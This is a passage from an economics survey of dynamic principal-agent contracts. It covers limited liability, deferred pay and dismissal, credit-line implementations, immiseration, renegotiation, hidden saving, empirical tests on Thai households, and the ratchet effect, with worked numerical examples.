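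Chiusolo, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing and duality-corrected contracts for volatility control*, show that this result needs an extra assumption, because a price on variance cannot always induce the level the principal wants. Suppose the manager can choose a variance of 1, 2 or 3, and the middle level costs the manager 1 while the others cost nothing. At a price of $g$ per unit of variance, the manager gets $g$, $2g-1$ or $3g$. The manager would choose the middle level only if $g$ were both at least 1 and at most −1, so no price induces it.

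Chiusolo and colleagues solve the problem with what they call a forcing contract, which penalises any realised variance other than 2. They also construct a contract that keeps the original form and adds a correction where the price fails. With either contract, the principal does as well as if it could choose the level of risk directly. Most models in the literature satisfy the missing assumption, so their conclusions stand, but the 2026 paper gives counterexamples where the assumption fails.

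### Deadlines, wage floors and other payments

Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract can leave the agent with unlimited losses. Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, keep the exponential utility and the fixed end date but require the final payment to be at least zero. The value promised to the agent then can never fall below zero, and if it reaches zero, the agent stops working. They prove that the principal's profit function is smooth, which is rare in such problems and lets them construct the best contract from observed output.

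The wage floor makes the agent's share of output change over time. Early on, the principal keeps the share low because a strong response to output could push the promise to zero and end useful work. As the deadline approaches, less useful work could be lost this way, and the share rises to Holmstrom and Milgrom's level. Before then, agents with higher promises get a larger share. This offers another explanation for Gibbons and Murphy's finding that executives' pay responds more to performance near retirement. It doesn't depend on reputation or on effort having lasting effects.

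Bovo and colleagues also prove that the principal gives the agent more than the outside option at the start. This premium buffers against early bad luck and grows with the length of the contract. Even so, the agent stops working before the deadline with positive probability.

In Sannikov's model, wages flow smoothly and respond to output only through the promise. Sung, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action*, let continuous pay respond immediately to each change in output. Their model also includes a signing bonus and a final lump sum, and the agent privately chooses how much to consume and save. They prove that, under certain concavity conditions, the solution of the agent's first-order conditions is the agent's best response, so it needs no separate check.

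In the solved example, both parties are risk-neutral about final wealth, and under the best contract the agent's pay rises and falls one for one with output, as in the franchise in the first section. If pay had to flow smoothly over time, the principal could get arbitrarily close to the same payoff, but no contract would achieve it exactly.

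## Deferred pay, dismissal and the agent's long-run path

A wage floor rules out fines, so an agent without savings can lose only the value of keeping the job. In the single-period example with a risk-neutral agent, the principal must leave the agent a rent of 1 to induce effort. Over several periods, the principal can use next period's rent both to reward success today and to induce effort next period.

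### Two periods with a wage floor

Suppose that example runs for two periods without discounting. Success again has probability 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without, and effort costs 1. If the principal wants effort in both periods regardless of the first-period outcome, the agent collects the second-period rent after a failure as well as after a success, so the prospect of that rent adds nothing to first-period incentives. The principal must pay the full bonus of 2.5 for each success, and expected pay over the two periods is 4.

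Now suppose that after a first-period failure the principal stops asking for effort and pays nothing in the second period. A first-period success then gives the agent a second-period rent of 1, so a first bonus of 1.5 is enough to reach the required 2.5. Expected pay falls to $0.8\times(1.5+2)=2.8$.

The contract saves the principal 1.2 but lowers expected output. With probability 0.2 the agent fails in the first period and then idles, which lowers the chance of a success in the second by 0.4. Expected output therefore falls by 0.08 times the difference in value between a success and a failure, so the principal gains if that difference is less than 15. The contract also makes effort worth paying for in more cases. In a single period, the principal wanted effort only if the difference was at least 5. Over two periods, this contract beats never asking for effort once the difference reaches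 about 3.9.

The principal may do even better by replacing the agent after a failure. The replacement needs an expected wage of 2, so total expected pay is $2.8+0.2\times2=3.2$.

| After a first failure | Expected pay | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps working | 4 | 1.6 |
| The agent idles without pay | 2.8 | 1.52 |
| A newcomer takes over | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Replacing the agent is cheaper than keeping the agent at work if finding a newcomer costs less than 4. The newcomer is no more able than the agent who failed, so dismissal is useful only because the agent expected it when choosing effort.

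*Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory: The Case of Risk-Neutrality* (Ohlendorf and Schmitz, 2012) shows that when the agent is risk-neutral and has no wealth, the principal induces more effort in the second period after a success than after a failure. Nieken and Schmitz tested a simple case in an experiment. Effort cost the agent 20 and guaranteed a success worth 70 to the principal; without effort, the agent succeeded half the time. A principal who rewarded each success separately had to pay a bonus of 40 per success, for a total profit of 60. Paying 60 only after two successes was enough to induce effort in both periods and raised the total profit to 80.

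Under contracts that paid only for two successes, 77 of 98 agents worked in the second period after an early success, compared with 2 of 25 after an early failure. When principals paid for each success separately, the first result made no significant difference to whether agents worked in the second period. Principals who offered 60 for two successes earned the most on average, as predicted, but only 12 percent of principals did so. The most common offer was 70, which splits the proceeds equally, and many principals explained such offers by saying they were fair.

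### Between dismissal and payment

With many periods, the principal can defer pay for much longer. *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2006) studies a manager who runs a project for investors. The project earns $\mu$ a year on average, with volatility $\sigma$. The manager alone sees the cash come in and can keep a fraction $\lambda$ of each dollar diverted. The manager is risk-neutral, has too little wealth to cover losses, and discounts the future at a rate $\gamma$ higher than the investors' rate $r$.

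Let $W$ be the total discounted value of what the investors still owe the manager. It follows

$$dW_t=\gamma W_t\,dt-dI_t+\lambda\,(dY_t-\mu\,dt),$$

where $dI_t$ is the manager's pay and $dY_t$ is the reported cash flow. A manager who hides a dollar gains $\lambda$ now and loses $\lambda$ in promised value, so hiding it brings no gain. A stronger link to results would also deter theft, but it would make $W$ fluctuate more and so bring dismissal closer.

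The manager loses the job when $W$ falls to $R$, the value of the outside option. The investors then recover only the liquidation value $L$, even if the project is still profitable. They cannot avoid this loss, because a manager who cannot be punished further would divert the cash.

At the other end, the investors pay nothing until $W$ reaches a level $\overline W$, and then pay out any excess. A dollar paid earlier would lower $W$ by a dollar and make dismissal more likely. Waiting also has a cost because the manager is impatient. The investors' profit $b(W)$ satisfies

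$$rb(W)=\mu+\gamma W b'(W)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2b''(W),$$

with $b(R)=L$, $b'(\overline W)=-1$ and $rb(\overline W)+\gamma\overline W=\mu$. The last condition determines how long to wait. At $\overline W$, the returns that the investors and the manager require on their claims use up the whole expected cash flow, and further delay no longer pays.

The same contract works if the investors see the cash but not the manager's effort, provided they always want effort. Suppose idling lowers the cash flow by $A$ a year and is worth $\lambda A$ to the manager. Idling then has the same effect on both sides as stealing $A$ a year. If idling lowers the cash flow only slightly, the investors may do better after some histories by letting the manager idle on a fixed wage.

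If the investors can replace the manager, as in Sannikov's model, a lower replacement cost raises $L$. The investors then lose less when they dismiss the manager, so they start paying sooner. Perks that come with running the firm strengthen incentives, since a dismissed manager loses them too.

### Debt, equity and a credit line

DeMarzo and Sannikov show that ordinary securities can reproduce this contract. The manager holds a fraction $\lambda$ of the shares, and the firm has long-term debt and a credit line with interest rate $\gamma$ and limit $(\overline W-R)/\lambda$. The unused credit reflects the firm's past results, since losses reduce it and profits restore it. The firm pays dividends only once it has repaid the credit line in full. If the balance exceeds the limit or the firm misses a payment on its debt, the firm defaults and the manager loses the job.

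For example, suppose the project earns 10 a year on average, the manager can keep half of any diverted cash, the outside option is worth nothing, and $\overline W$ is 20. The manager's discount rate and the credit line's interest rate are both 10 percent, and the investors' discount rate is 5 percent. The credit limit is then 40, and the debt has a face value of 120 and pays 6 a year in interest.

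| Balance on the credit line | Manager's promised value | Yearly interest on the credit line | Expected cash left after all interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At a balance of 30, the manager could draw the remaining 10, pay it out as a dividend and default. The manager's half of the dividend would be 5, exactly the value of continuing. With more debt, the manager would prefer to draw the rest of the credit line at once, and with less debt would hoard cash in the firm to delay default.

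Riskier projects need a longer credit line and can carry less long-term debt. For very risky ones, the calculated debt is negative, so the firm must keep a cash deposit with the lender while borrowing from it at a higher rate. Many firms do hold cash while borrowing at higher rates, which is otherwise puzzling. In the model, the manager is indifferent to extra risk, and outside shareholders prefer less of it whenever the debt and the credit line together exceed the liquidation value, so the familiar worry that shareholders will gamble with the lenders' money does not arise.

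Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic Security Design*, reach the same contract by starting with a model with separate periods and letting their length shrink to zero. Their firm uses cash reserves in place of a credit line, and the firm shrinks or closes when the reserves run out. If the manager can keep more of any diverted cash, the firm holds smaller reserves and is more likely to default. *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990) studies a simpler rule with a similar limit on losses. The agent earns a constant wage and keeps the job until cumulative losses, measured against a required rate of profit, exceed a fixed maximum.

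### Firms that outgrow the problem

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the agent is certain to be dismissed eventually. Payments stop the promise from rising above $\overline W$, so a long enough run of bad luck brings it down to $R$. Dismissal is no longer certain if the entrepreneur is as patient as the lender, as *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics* (Clementi and Hopenhayn, 2006) assumes.

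In their model, the lender also chooses how much working capital $k$ to advance each period. The project succeeds with probability $p$ and then yields revenue $R(k)$, which the lender cannot see. An entrepreneur who hides a success keeps the revenue. To prevent this while taking all the revenue as repayment, the lender needs

$$R(k)\le\delta\,(V_H-V_L),$$

where $V_H$ and $V_L$ are the values of the entrepreneur's claim on the firm after a reported success and a reported failure. More capital means more to steal and so requires a wider gap. The wider gap is costly because it raises the risk of liquidation, so the lender advances less than the efficient amount.

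The entrepreneur takes nothing out of the firm at first. Every success goes to the lender and raises the entrepreneur's claim, and every failure lowers it. The claim can end in two ways:

- It can become too small to support the firm. Below some level $V_r$, the lender holds a lottery that liquidates the firm with probability $(V_r-V)/V_r$ and otherwise restores the claim to $V_r$.
- It can reach $pR(k^*)/(1-\delta)$, where $k^*$ is the efficient amount of capital. The firm then gets $k^*$ in every later period, whatever happens.

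With the parameters of Clementi and Hopenhayn's numerical example, the entrepreneur's claim has to reach 17.1 to attain the second level, while an efficiently run firm is worth only about 10.3. The difference of 6.8 works like a bank deposit whose interest pays for working capital forever, so the entrepreneur no longer needs the lender's money and the incentive problem disappears.

In simulations, young firms are small, grow fast and erratically, and often fail, while older firms are larger and safer. Real firms show the same pattern, but this is weak evidence for the model because, as Clementi and Hopenhayn acknowledge, theories without hidden action predict it too. In one such theory, entrepreneurs gradually learn how productive they are, and the less productive ones leave.

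### Monitoring in place of dismissal

A principal who can check the agent's work directly has less need for deferred pay and the threat of dismissal. In the single-period example with a wage floor, suppose a check catches an idle agent half the time, and an agent caught idling gets no bonus. The required bonus falls from 2.5 to 1.67 and expected pay falls from 2 to 1.33, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.67.

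In a long relationship, monitoring also allows promised value to respond less to results, so bad luck leads to dismissal less often. Piskorski and Westerfield (2016), in *Optimal Dynamic Contracts with Moral Hazard and Costly Monitoring*, add monitoring to a continuous-time contract and find that dismissal then occurs only if it is relatively cheap. As performance worsens, monitoring can rise over one range of past results and fall over another.

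The principal may also choose what kind of evidence to look for. In Wong (2022), *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, if the principal does not need effort to last forever, the best scheme is a trial period in which one piece of bad news can end the job and one piece of good news can lead to tenure.

### Why rewards tend to come late

Deferred reward does not depend on hidden effort. Clementi and Hopenhayn compare their results with a model in which the lender sees the revenue but cannot force the entrepreneur to repay. There the entrepreneur's claim never falls, and no firm closes. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies the general case of such relationships, where everyone observes everything but the agent can break the agreement. He proves that after a finite number of periods, every efficient agreement reaches the continuation that is best for the agent among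 the efficient agreements the agent would keep.

A reward due in period 10 deters the agent from cheating in every earlier period, while a reward given in period 1 no longer deters cheating once it has been paid. Deferring rewards therefore lets the principal ask for more work early on, and both sides can share the gain.

A small version of Ray's employment example shows the path. Working $h$ hours produces $h$ units of output and costs the worker $h^2/2$. The discount factor is 0.4. A worker who shirks keeps the current wage and then loses the job, with nothing available elsewhere. Each period's wage must at least cover the cost of the work. The efficient number of hours is 1, but the employer cannot get the worker to supply it at this discount factor. The employer's best agreement is as follows.

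| Period | Hours | Wage | Worker's surplus | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 and later | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

The worker's surplus from period 3 on is worth 0.8 in period 3 and 0.32 in period 2, which is just enough to deter shirking on 0.8 hours of work. In period 1 the surplus is further away, so it can deter shirking on only 0.51 hours. If the worker had all the bargaining power, the agreement would start with the period 3 terms and defer no pay.

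The theorem requires the principal to honour the current period's terms, though it may leave at the start of any period. Both parties must also have the same discount factor, and the temptation to cheat must limit what they can agree. In the example, efficient hours become enforceable at a discount factor of 0.5, but only if the worker receives the whole surplus from the next period on. At higher discount factors, part of that surplus is enough. The employer still gains by postponing the worker's reward, but the agreement need not end on the terms best for the worker. Ray also raises a concern about the employer's credibility, because an employer who earns nothing from senior workers has little reason to keep them.

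Bad luck and impatience both weaken this tendency. When effort is hidden, the agent's prospects do not rise steadily, because failures lower them. When the agent is more impatient than the principal, as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, deferral stops at the payment point.

### Immiseration

If the agent is risk-averse and the relationship never ends, promised utility can drift down instead of up. Thomas and Worrall proved this in 1990 for an insurer and a person whose income the insurer cannot observe. When the person reports a low income, they get help now but are promised less utility later, since otherwise they would always report a low income. Under the best contract, promised utility falls towards its lower bound with probability one, a result economists call immiseration. Atkeson and Lucas showed in 1992 that it also holds for a population that shares a fixed total of goods in each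 period. Inequality then grows without limit, and a vanishing fraction of people eventually consume almost everything.

Golosov and colleagues give a proof for people whose changing needs are private information. The proof relies on the cost of promising a little more utility, which is $-P'(v)$ in the earlier notation.

1. As under the best contract with hidden effort, the expected cost next period equals the cost today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.
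2. The cost cannot be negative, and a martingale that is never negative settles down to some finite limit with probability one.
3. Suppose that limit were positive. Promised utility would then settle at some level above its lower bound. But at any such level, the insurer has to cut the promise by a definite amount whenever the person reports high need, and such reports never stop. Promised utility therefore cannot settle there.
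4. The limit must be zero. More utility costs almost nothing only when the person has almost nothing, so promised utility must approach its lower bound.

Steps 1 and 4 can both hold because the average cost can stay constant while almost every path goes to zero. With logarithmic utility, for example, each report multiplies the person's general level of consumption by a random factor with an average of one. Suppose the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Average consumption never changes, but one rise and one fall together multiply consumption by 0.99. The median person is left with 82 percent of the starting level after 40 periods, 61 percent after 100 and less than 1 percent after 1,000. The average stays constant because a shrinking group of very lucky people consumes enough to make up the difference.

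With yearly periods, the effect in this example is modest over a working life and becomes extreme only over many generations. The person agrees to the contract at the start because it insures them better in the early years than any alternative. By contrast, someone who saves alone at an interest rate equal to the discount rate tends to grow rich. Marginal utility is then the martingale, and Chamberlain and Wilson showed in 2000 that consumption eventually grows without limit if income stays uncertain enough.

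### What prevents immiseration

Step 3 assumes that the insurer can always lower the promise further. Suppose instead that it may never promise less than some level above the lower bound. Near this floor, it can no longer cut the promises of people who ask for help, so it has to encourage honest reports by raising the promises of those who report low need. People at the floor therefore move up again. Golosov and colleagues prove that promises then settle into the same stable spread of rich and poor from any starting point.

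Freedom to leave can create such a floor. In a 1995 model by Phelan, agents can move to a competing insurer, so no insurer can hold them to less than its rivals would offer.

A floor has this effect only if the relationship continues there. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the manager's job ends when the promise to the manager reaches its minimum. The relationship may also end when the promise is high, as in Sannikov's model, where some agents retire rich because they have become too expensive to motivate. Immiseration can occur only if the insurer still gains from providing insurance however much it owes.

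Farhi and Werning (2007) found another way out, which depends on how much a planner cares about the future. Suppose each generation values its descendants with a discount factor $\beta$, while the planner also cares about those descendants directly and so uses a higher factor $\hat\beta$. If $k(v)$ is the social value of promising $v$, the best plan satisfies

$$E[k'(v')]=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,k'(v),$$

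where $v'$ is the next generation's promise. The slope of $k$ therefore tends to shrink towards zero. For this planner the slope is zero at the top of the curve, at a moderate promise, because very low promises harm people whose welfare counts. Promises that have drifted too high or too low tend to return towards that level. With $\beta=0.95$ and $\hat\beta=0.97$, the expected slope halves about every 33 periods.

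The planner's patience has this effect only if the planner also cares about later generations. For an insurer that cares only about its costs, the slope is zero at the bottom, where people have nothing. If that insurer is more patient than the people it insures, it gives them more consumption early and less later, and their promised utility falls even faster.

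## Short-term contracts, renegotiation and hidden saving

Most of the contracts since Rogerson's two-period model require full commitment, so the principal keeps paying an agent who has become expensive, and the agent keeps working even when other employers would offer better terms. Yet many employers and workers sign for a year at a time. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, note that economists usually explain this by the cost of writing and enforcing a contract that covers every contingency. They instead study how much efficiency the parties lose by not committing for longer, and find that under some conditions the loss is zero.

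### When a chain of short contracts is enough

Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, prove that a long-term contract has no advantage over a series of short ones if four conditions hold:

- Contracts can depend on everything that both parties observe.
- Whenever the parties sign a contract, both know the technology and each other's preferences over future contracts.
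- The agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal.
- At every date the frontier of attainable payoffs slopes down, so neither party can gain unless the other loses.

In the two-period example with the risk-averse agent, the best long-term contract would break down without commitment, because the principal would switch to a cheaper newcomer after an early success and the agent would quit after an early failure.

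Now suppose that contracts last one period and that employers can see the agent's bank account. Any employer would hire the agent in the second period at an expected wage of 26. The interest rate is zero. The first contract pays 30.13 for a success, on condition that the agent deposits 2.56. It pays 7 for a failure, and the agent borrows 9.

| First result | First wage | First-period consumption | Bank balance | Second wage after success | Second wage after failure | Expected second wage |
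|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.13 | 27.56 | 2.56 | 30.50 | 8 | 26 |
| Failure | 7 | 16 | −9 | 29.25 | 13 | 26 |

After the agent has drawn on the deposit or repaid the loan, consumption is the same in every case as under the long-term contract. The incentives are therefore the same, and so is the total expected wage bill of 51.5. But the principal now expects to pay 26 in the second period whatever happened in the first, because the agent's bank balance, rather than the contract, carries the effect of the first-period result. The principal therefore has no reason to prefer a newcomer. An agent who failed still expects a utility of only 3, but can't escape this by changing employers, because the debt remains.

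In general, if the frontier slopes down, the best long-term contract must remain efficient after every history, by the same reasoning that justified using promised utility as a record of the past. The parties can then use the bank to move payments between dates so that the principal expects to break even from each date onwards. Both are then willing to sign the next short contract when it comes due, provided they agree on what that contract is worth to each of them.

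The bank has to be able to collect the debt, and employers have to see the account. In Rogerson's model, the agent would like to save more than the contract allows.

The condition on the frontier fails in the example with a wage floor. There the principal cut expected pay over two periods from 4 to 2.8 by letting the agent idle without pay after an early failure. Suppose a success is worth 10 more than a failure. Once the agent has failed, a new contract with a bonus of 2.5 would raise the agent's expected payoff from 0 to 1 and the principal's from 4 to 6, so both would sign it. An agent who expects this is no longer deterred by the threat of idleness, and expected pay goes back to 4. The threat works only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Dismissal is a more credible threat. If the principal can replace the agent at no cost, a newcomer is just as profitable, so the principal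 has no reason to take the old agent back.

Sannikov credits the same paper, along with Radner's 1985 article, with showing that efficiency becomes attainable as the agent's discount rate goes to zero. A patient agent with a bank account can pay a fixed fee to keep the output, as in the franchise, and if the agent's savings are large enough, they can absorb good and bad luck.

### How much commitment is necessary

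*The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem* (Malcomson and Spinnewyn, 1988) shows that a long-term contract can improve on a series of short ones only if, in some circumstances, it holds one party to a payoff below what that party could get from a new short contract. In the example, the long-term contract does this to the principal after a success and to the agent after a failure. If the principal can monitor the agent's saving, the bank account makes both commitments unnecessary.

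Salanie and Rey's scheme works without the bank. Each contract covers two periods, and after one period the parties replace it with another two-period contract. Suppose the running example lasts three periods and the agent fails in the first. The best long-term contract then gives the agent 6.67 units of utility, net of effort, over the remaining two periods, or 3.33 in each. A contract that expires after the second period can't lower the third period's utility below the 4 available elsewhere. But it can set the second period's utility at 2.67, which brings the total to 6.67. When the second period arrives, the principal can save money by spreading the penalty evenly, and the agent loses nothing by agreeing. So they sign a new contract that gives the agent 3.33 in each of the last two periods.

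This requires both parties to commit for one period beyond the current one. Fudenberg and colleagues' result requires no such commitment between principal and agent, but it requires a lender who can enforce claims on the agent.

### Renegotiating before the result is known

Even when a court enforces contracts, the parties can replace one by mutual consent. In the schemes above, they renegotiate after a result becomes public and before the agent next chooses an effort, when neither knows anything the other doesn't. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, study what happens if they can renegotiate after the agent has chosen an effort but before the result appears.

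In the single-period example, the contract pays 30.25 for a success and 9 for a failure. Once the agent has worked, the risk serves no purpose. The principal could then offer a flat wage of 25, which is worth as much to the agent and costs 1 less on average. But an agent who foresees this offer will idle and collect the 25. So no contract can make the agent work with certainty.

The agent can still work with some probability $x$ below 1. The principal then doesn't know whether the agent worked, and offers a choice between a flat wage of 16 and the risky contract. An agent who worked takes the risky contract. An agent who idled would get an expected utility of 4 from either, and takes the flat wage.

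The principal is still tempted to offer more insurance to an agent who worked. The difficulty is that safer terms would also attract an agent who idled, unless the flat wage rises too. Raising the utility of the flat wage by a small amount $\varepsilon$ costs $8\varepsilon$ if the agent idled. It allows the principal to narrow the risky contract's gap by $2.5\varepsilon$, which saves $2\varepsilon$ if the agent worked. The original terms survive only if

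$$8(1-x)\ge 2x,\quad\text{that is,}\quad x\le 0.8.$$

So the principal can get effort at most 80 percent of the time. If a success is worth 50 more than a failure, the net gain from inducing effort falls from 10 to 8.

The principal could raise $x$ by paying the agent more. In the example, an agent who is better off minds risk less, so there is less to gain from renegotiating. With a rent of $R$ units of utility, the highest possible $x$ is $(4+R)/(5+R)$. But the rent is expensive, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth at least 625 more than a failure. Fudenberg and Tirole show that for exponential and logarithmic utility a rent doesn't raise $x$ at all, so the principal never pays one.

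Fudenberg and Tirole offer an explanation for why an indifferent agent would seem to randomise in exactly the proportions the principal needs. Agents may differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the principal can't observe these differences. Agents who mind effort less choose to work and the others idle, so no one has to randomise, but the principal faces the same uncertainty as if they did.

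The problem is most serious when results take years to appear, as with bank loans or a chief executive's strategy. Later evidence may reveal a lot about effort, but the delay gives the parties time to renegotiate. Fudenberg and Tirole suggest this may be why some executives' pay doesn't depend on how the firm does after they retire, and why many executives can choose how risky their pay is, for instance by turning a bonus into stock options. They describe their evidence for these patterns as a casual impression, and taxes or a wish to diversify could produce the same patterns.

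The result also depends on who proposes the new terms. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, contrasts this result with work by Ma and by Matthews, who found that the second best is still achievable if the agent makes the offer. The principal can take a request for insurance as a sign that the agent shirked, and refuse it.

### Why an agent who idles also saves

If the agent can save in secret, the principal no longer knows how rich the agent is, or which contracts the agent would accept. This violates Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition on preferences. Secret saving also undermines incentives because, as in the two-period contract with memory, savings make it easier to idle. Idling in turn makes savings more useful, because an idle agent is more likely to fail.

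After an early success in that contract, the agent's plans compare as follows.

| Plan after an early success | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|
| Idle next period, save nothing | 0 |
| Save 1.2 and work | 0.003 |
| Save 5.6 and idle | 0.086 |

The principal cannot fix this just by adjusting the contract until a working agent has no wish to save and an agent without savings has no wish to idle. In the cheapest such contract, an agent without savings is indifferent between working and idling. But idling makes failure more likely, which raises the expected value of money tomorrow above its value today, so an agent who idles and saves a little comes out ahead. To prevent this, the gap between the rewards for success and failure has to exceed 2.5.

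In the earlier recursive argument, ruling out single deviations was enough because an agent who had idled once faced the same choices afterwards as one who had not. Secret savings change those choices. Promised utility also no longer adequately summarizes the past, since the same contract is worth different amounts to agents with different balances. Mitchell and Zhang (2010) point out in *Unemployment Insurance with Hidden Savings* that when the first-order approach fails, a recursive formulation would have to track infinitely many numbers.

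Unemployment insurance is the standard application. The insurer sees whether a person has a job but not how hard they search for one. Mitchell and Zhang cite evidence from Card, Chetty and Weber that people who are richer for reasons outside their control take longer to find work but don't end up with higher wages. This suggests that wealth weakens the incentive to search.

Kocherlakota (2004), in *Figuring out the Impact of Hidden Savings on Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, shows that the first-order approach can fail in this problem and solves the case in which disutility is proportional to effort. In the solution, consumption stays constant during unemployment and jumps to a higher constant level when the person finds a job. Mitchell and Zhang show that this solution depends on the insurer wanting a moderate search effort. With proportional disutility, someone willing to search moderately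 is equally willing not to search, and the chance to save makes them prefer not to. The insurer can prevent this only by keeping the person so short of money today that saving is unattractive, so it does better to ask for full effort.

Mitchell and Zhang solve that case for exponential utility. The binding incentive constraint is that of a person who has never searched and has been saving all along, so it is not enough to check the incentives of people who have followed the rules. Under the best contract, consumption falls during unemployment, and it falls faster than it would if the insurer could see savings. The insurer can implement this contract with a benefit that rises over time and a constant tax on later wages. Consumption can fall while benefits rise if the person borrows at first and repays later.

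Hidden saving does less damage in some settings. If effort costs money instead of causing disutility and utility is exponential, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract, wealth doesn't affect the choice of effort. The principal then knows the agent's preferences over contracts without observing the agent's savings. The first-order approach also works if the disutility of effort rises steeply enough. Mitchell and Zhang cite numerical checks by Abraham and Pavoni that confirm this for a wide range of such cases.

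### What is left of insurance

When effort is hidden, the insurer can still see the result and base payments on it. If income itself is hidden, secret saving can eliminate insurance. *Efficient Allocations with Hidden Income and Hidden Storage* (Cole and Kocherlakota, 2001) starts from a 1985 result by Allen, in which a person can secretly borrow and lend at the insurer's interest rate. They care only about the total present value of the insurer's payments, and will report whatever income history maximises it. The total therefore can't depend on the reports, so the insurer provides only the borrowing and lending that a bank would.

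Cole and Kocherlakota allow secret saving but not secret borrowing, so it seems the insurer could help people with low incomes by paying them early. People who are short of money today value early payments, while those with plenty care more about the total. Suppose the insurer pays 3 today to anyone who reports a low income and takes back 2 tomorrow. With no interest, someone with a high income can claim the 3, save 2 for the repayment, and keep 1. The insurer could deter false claims by making the low-income option worth less in total, but this would take resources from the people it wants to help.

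The best remaining arrangement gives everyone the same total, and each person spreads it over time as well as possible. People can reach the same outcome by trading risk-free bonds. This gives a reason for the assumption in many economic models that people can borrow and save but can't insure their incomes. The result requires that people become no more averse to a given gamble as they get richer, and that they are willing enough to save, either because the return is high or because the worst possible income is very low.

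In this setting the insurer gains nothing from storing goods publicly. But in *Efficient risk sharing with limited commitment and storage*, Abraham and Laczó (2014) find that public storage can improve risk sharing when incomes are visible but people are free to leave, because it gives them more reason to stay.

### Which regime fits Thai households

Karaivanov and Townsend (2014), in *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, ask which of these arrangements best describes households that run small businesses in Thailand. Their rural sample follows 531 households in 16 villages from 1999 to 2005, and their urban sample follows 475 households from 2005 to 2009. They compare six regimes:

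- autarky, in which a household can only consume its income or invest it in its own business;
- saving only;
- saving and borrowing at a fixed interest rate;
- moral hazard, in which an insurer sees assets and income but not effort;
- limited commitment, in which the insurer sees everything but the household can walk away;
- full information, with complete insurance.

For each regime, Karaivanov and Townsend compute the best arrangement with linear programs like those of Phelan and Townsend. They then choose the preferences, starting conditions and degree of measurement error that make the observed data most likely. Finally, they use a statistical test to compare the regimes in pairs and see which model is closer to the data, without assuming that either is correct.

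| Data used | Best fit, rural households, 1999 | Best fit, urban households, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption and income | Moral hazard, tied with full information and limited commitment | Moral hazard |
| Business assets, investment and income | Saving only | Saving only |
| All of these | Saving only | Moral hazard |

The rural results differ by type of data because households smooth consumption fairly well but adjust their business assets very little. Rural households with few assets earn high returns on them, which suggests that they can't raise the money to expand. Family ties seem to help households smooth consumption. Among the 391 rural households with relatives in the sample, the moral hazard and full information models fit consumption and income data best, but the saving-only model still fits best once the data include investment. Almost every test rejects autarky.

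The urban result is less secure than the table suggests. When Karaivanov and Townsend assume a specific production function, moral hazard ties with full information and limited commitment on the full urban data for 2005. The rural result also becomes less clear when they allow for costs of adjusting investment, because full information then ties with saving only. The computations are coarse, with only five levels each for assets, income and promised utility. In simulated data with large measurement errors, the method often can't distinguish the regimes unless it uses consumption and investment together.

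None of the six regimes combines hidden effort with hidden saving. Cole and Kocherlakota's theory offers one reason why villagers might have access only to saving and simple loans, but the test takes those limits as given. In a working-paper version, Karaivanov and Townsend also tried regimes with hidden output and hidden investment, and again found that simple saving and borrowing fit the rural data better, while contracts shaped by private information fit the urban data better.

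Other researchers have used consumption data alone to test which of two equations fits better: the ordinary Euler equation, which should hold if people save freely, or the inverse Euler equation, which should hold under the best contract with hidden effort and visible savings. Karaivanov and Townsend report that Ligon made this comparison in Indian villages, and Kocherlakota and Pistaferri made a related one in the United States, Britain and Italy. The evidence in both studies favoured private information. But when Karaivanov and Townsend applied Ligon's test to their Thai data, the result depended on the sample and the other variables they included.

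## Private information that lasts and learning on the job

An agent's secret savings are private information that carries over from one period to the next. Agents may also have lasting private knowledge of their own ability or the difficulty of the job. The principal can learn about ability and difficulty from early results, and an agent who expects this may work less, or more, to influence what the principal learns.

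### The ratchet effect

Suppose a job costs a worker either 1 or 2 per period. The cost never changes, and only the worker knows it. The principal values the finished job at 2.5, considers both costs equally likely, and can sign contracts for only one period at a time. If there were only one period, the principal would offer a wage of 1. The worker would accept with probability one half, so the expected profit would be 0.75. A wage of 2, which the worker would always accept, would yield a profit of 0.5.

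Suppose there is also a second period, with a weight of $\delta=0.8$. A worker who accepts 1 in the first period reveals a low cost and gets the same offer again. A worker who refuses appears to have a high cost, so the principal then offers 2, which is still profitable. A low-cost worker who refuses can therefore collect a rent of 1 in the second period, worth $\delta$ today. To hire low-cost workers in the first period, the principal has to pay them $1+\delta=1.8$. Total expected profit is then 1.15, compared with 1.35 if the principal could commit to offering 1 in both periods.

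Good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow, so agents hide how productive they are. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories for this reason.

The weight on the second period can exceed 1 if that period represents years of work after a short trial. The early wage then has to be above 2, and high-cost workers accept it too, because they can do the job once at a profit and leave before the low pay begins. The principal can therefore no longer use the early wage to separate the two types.

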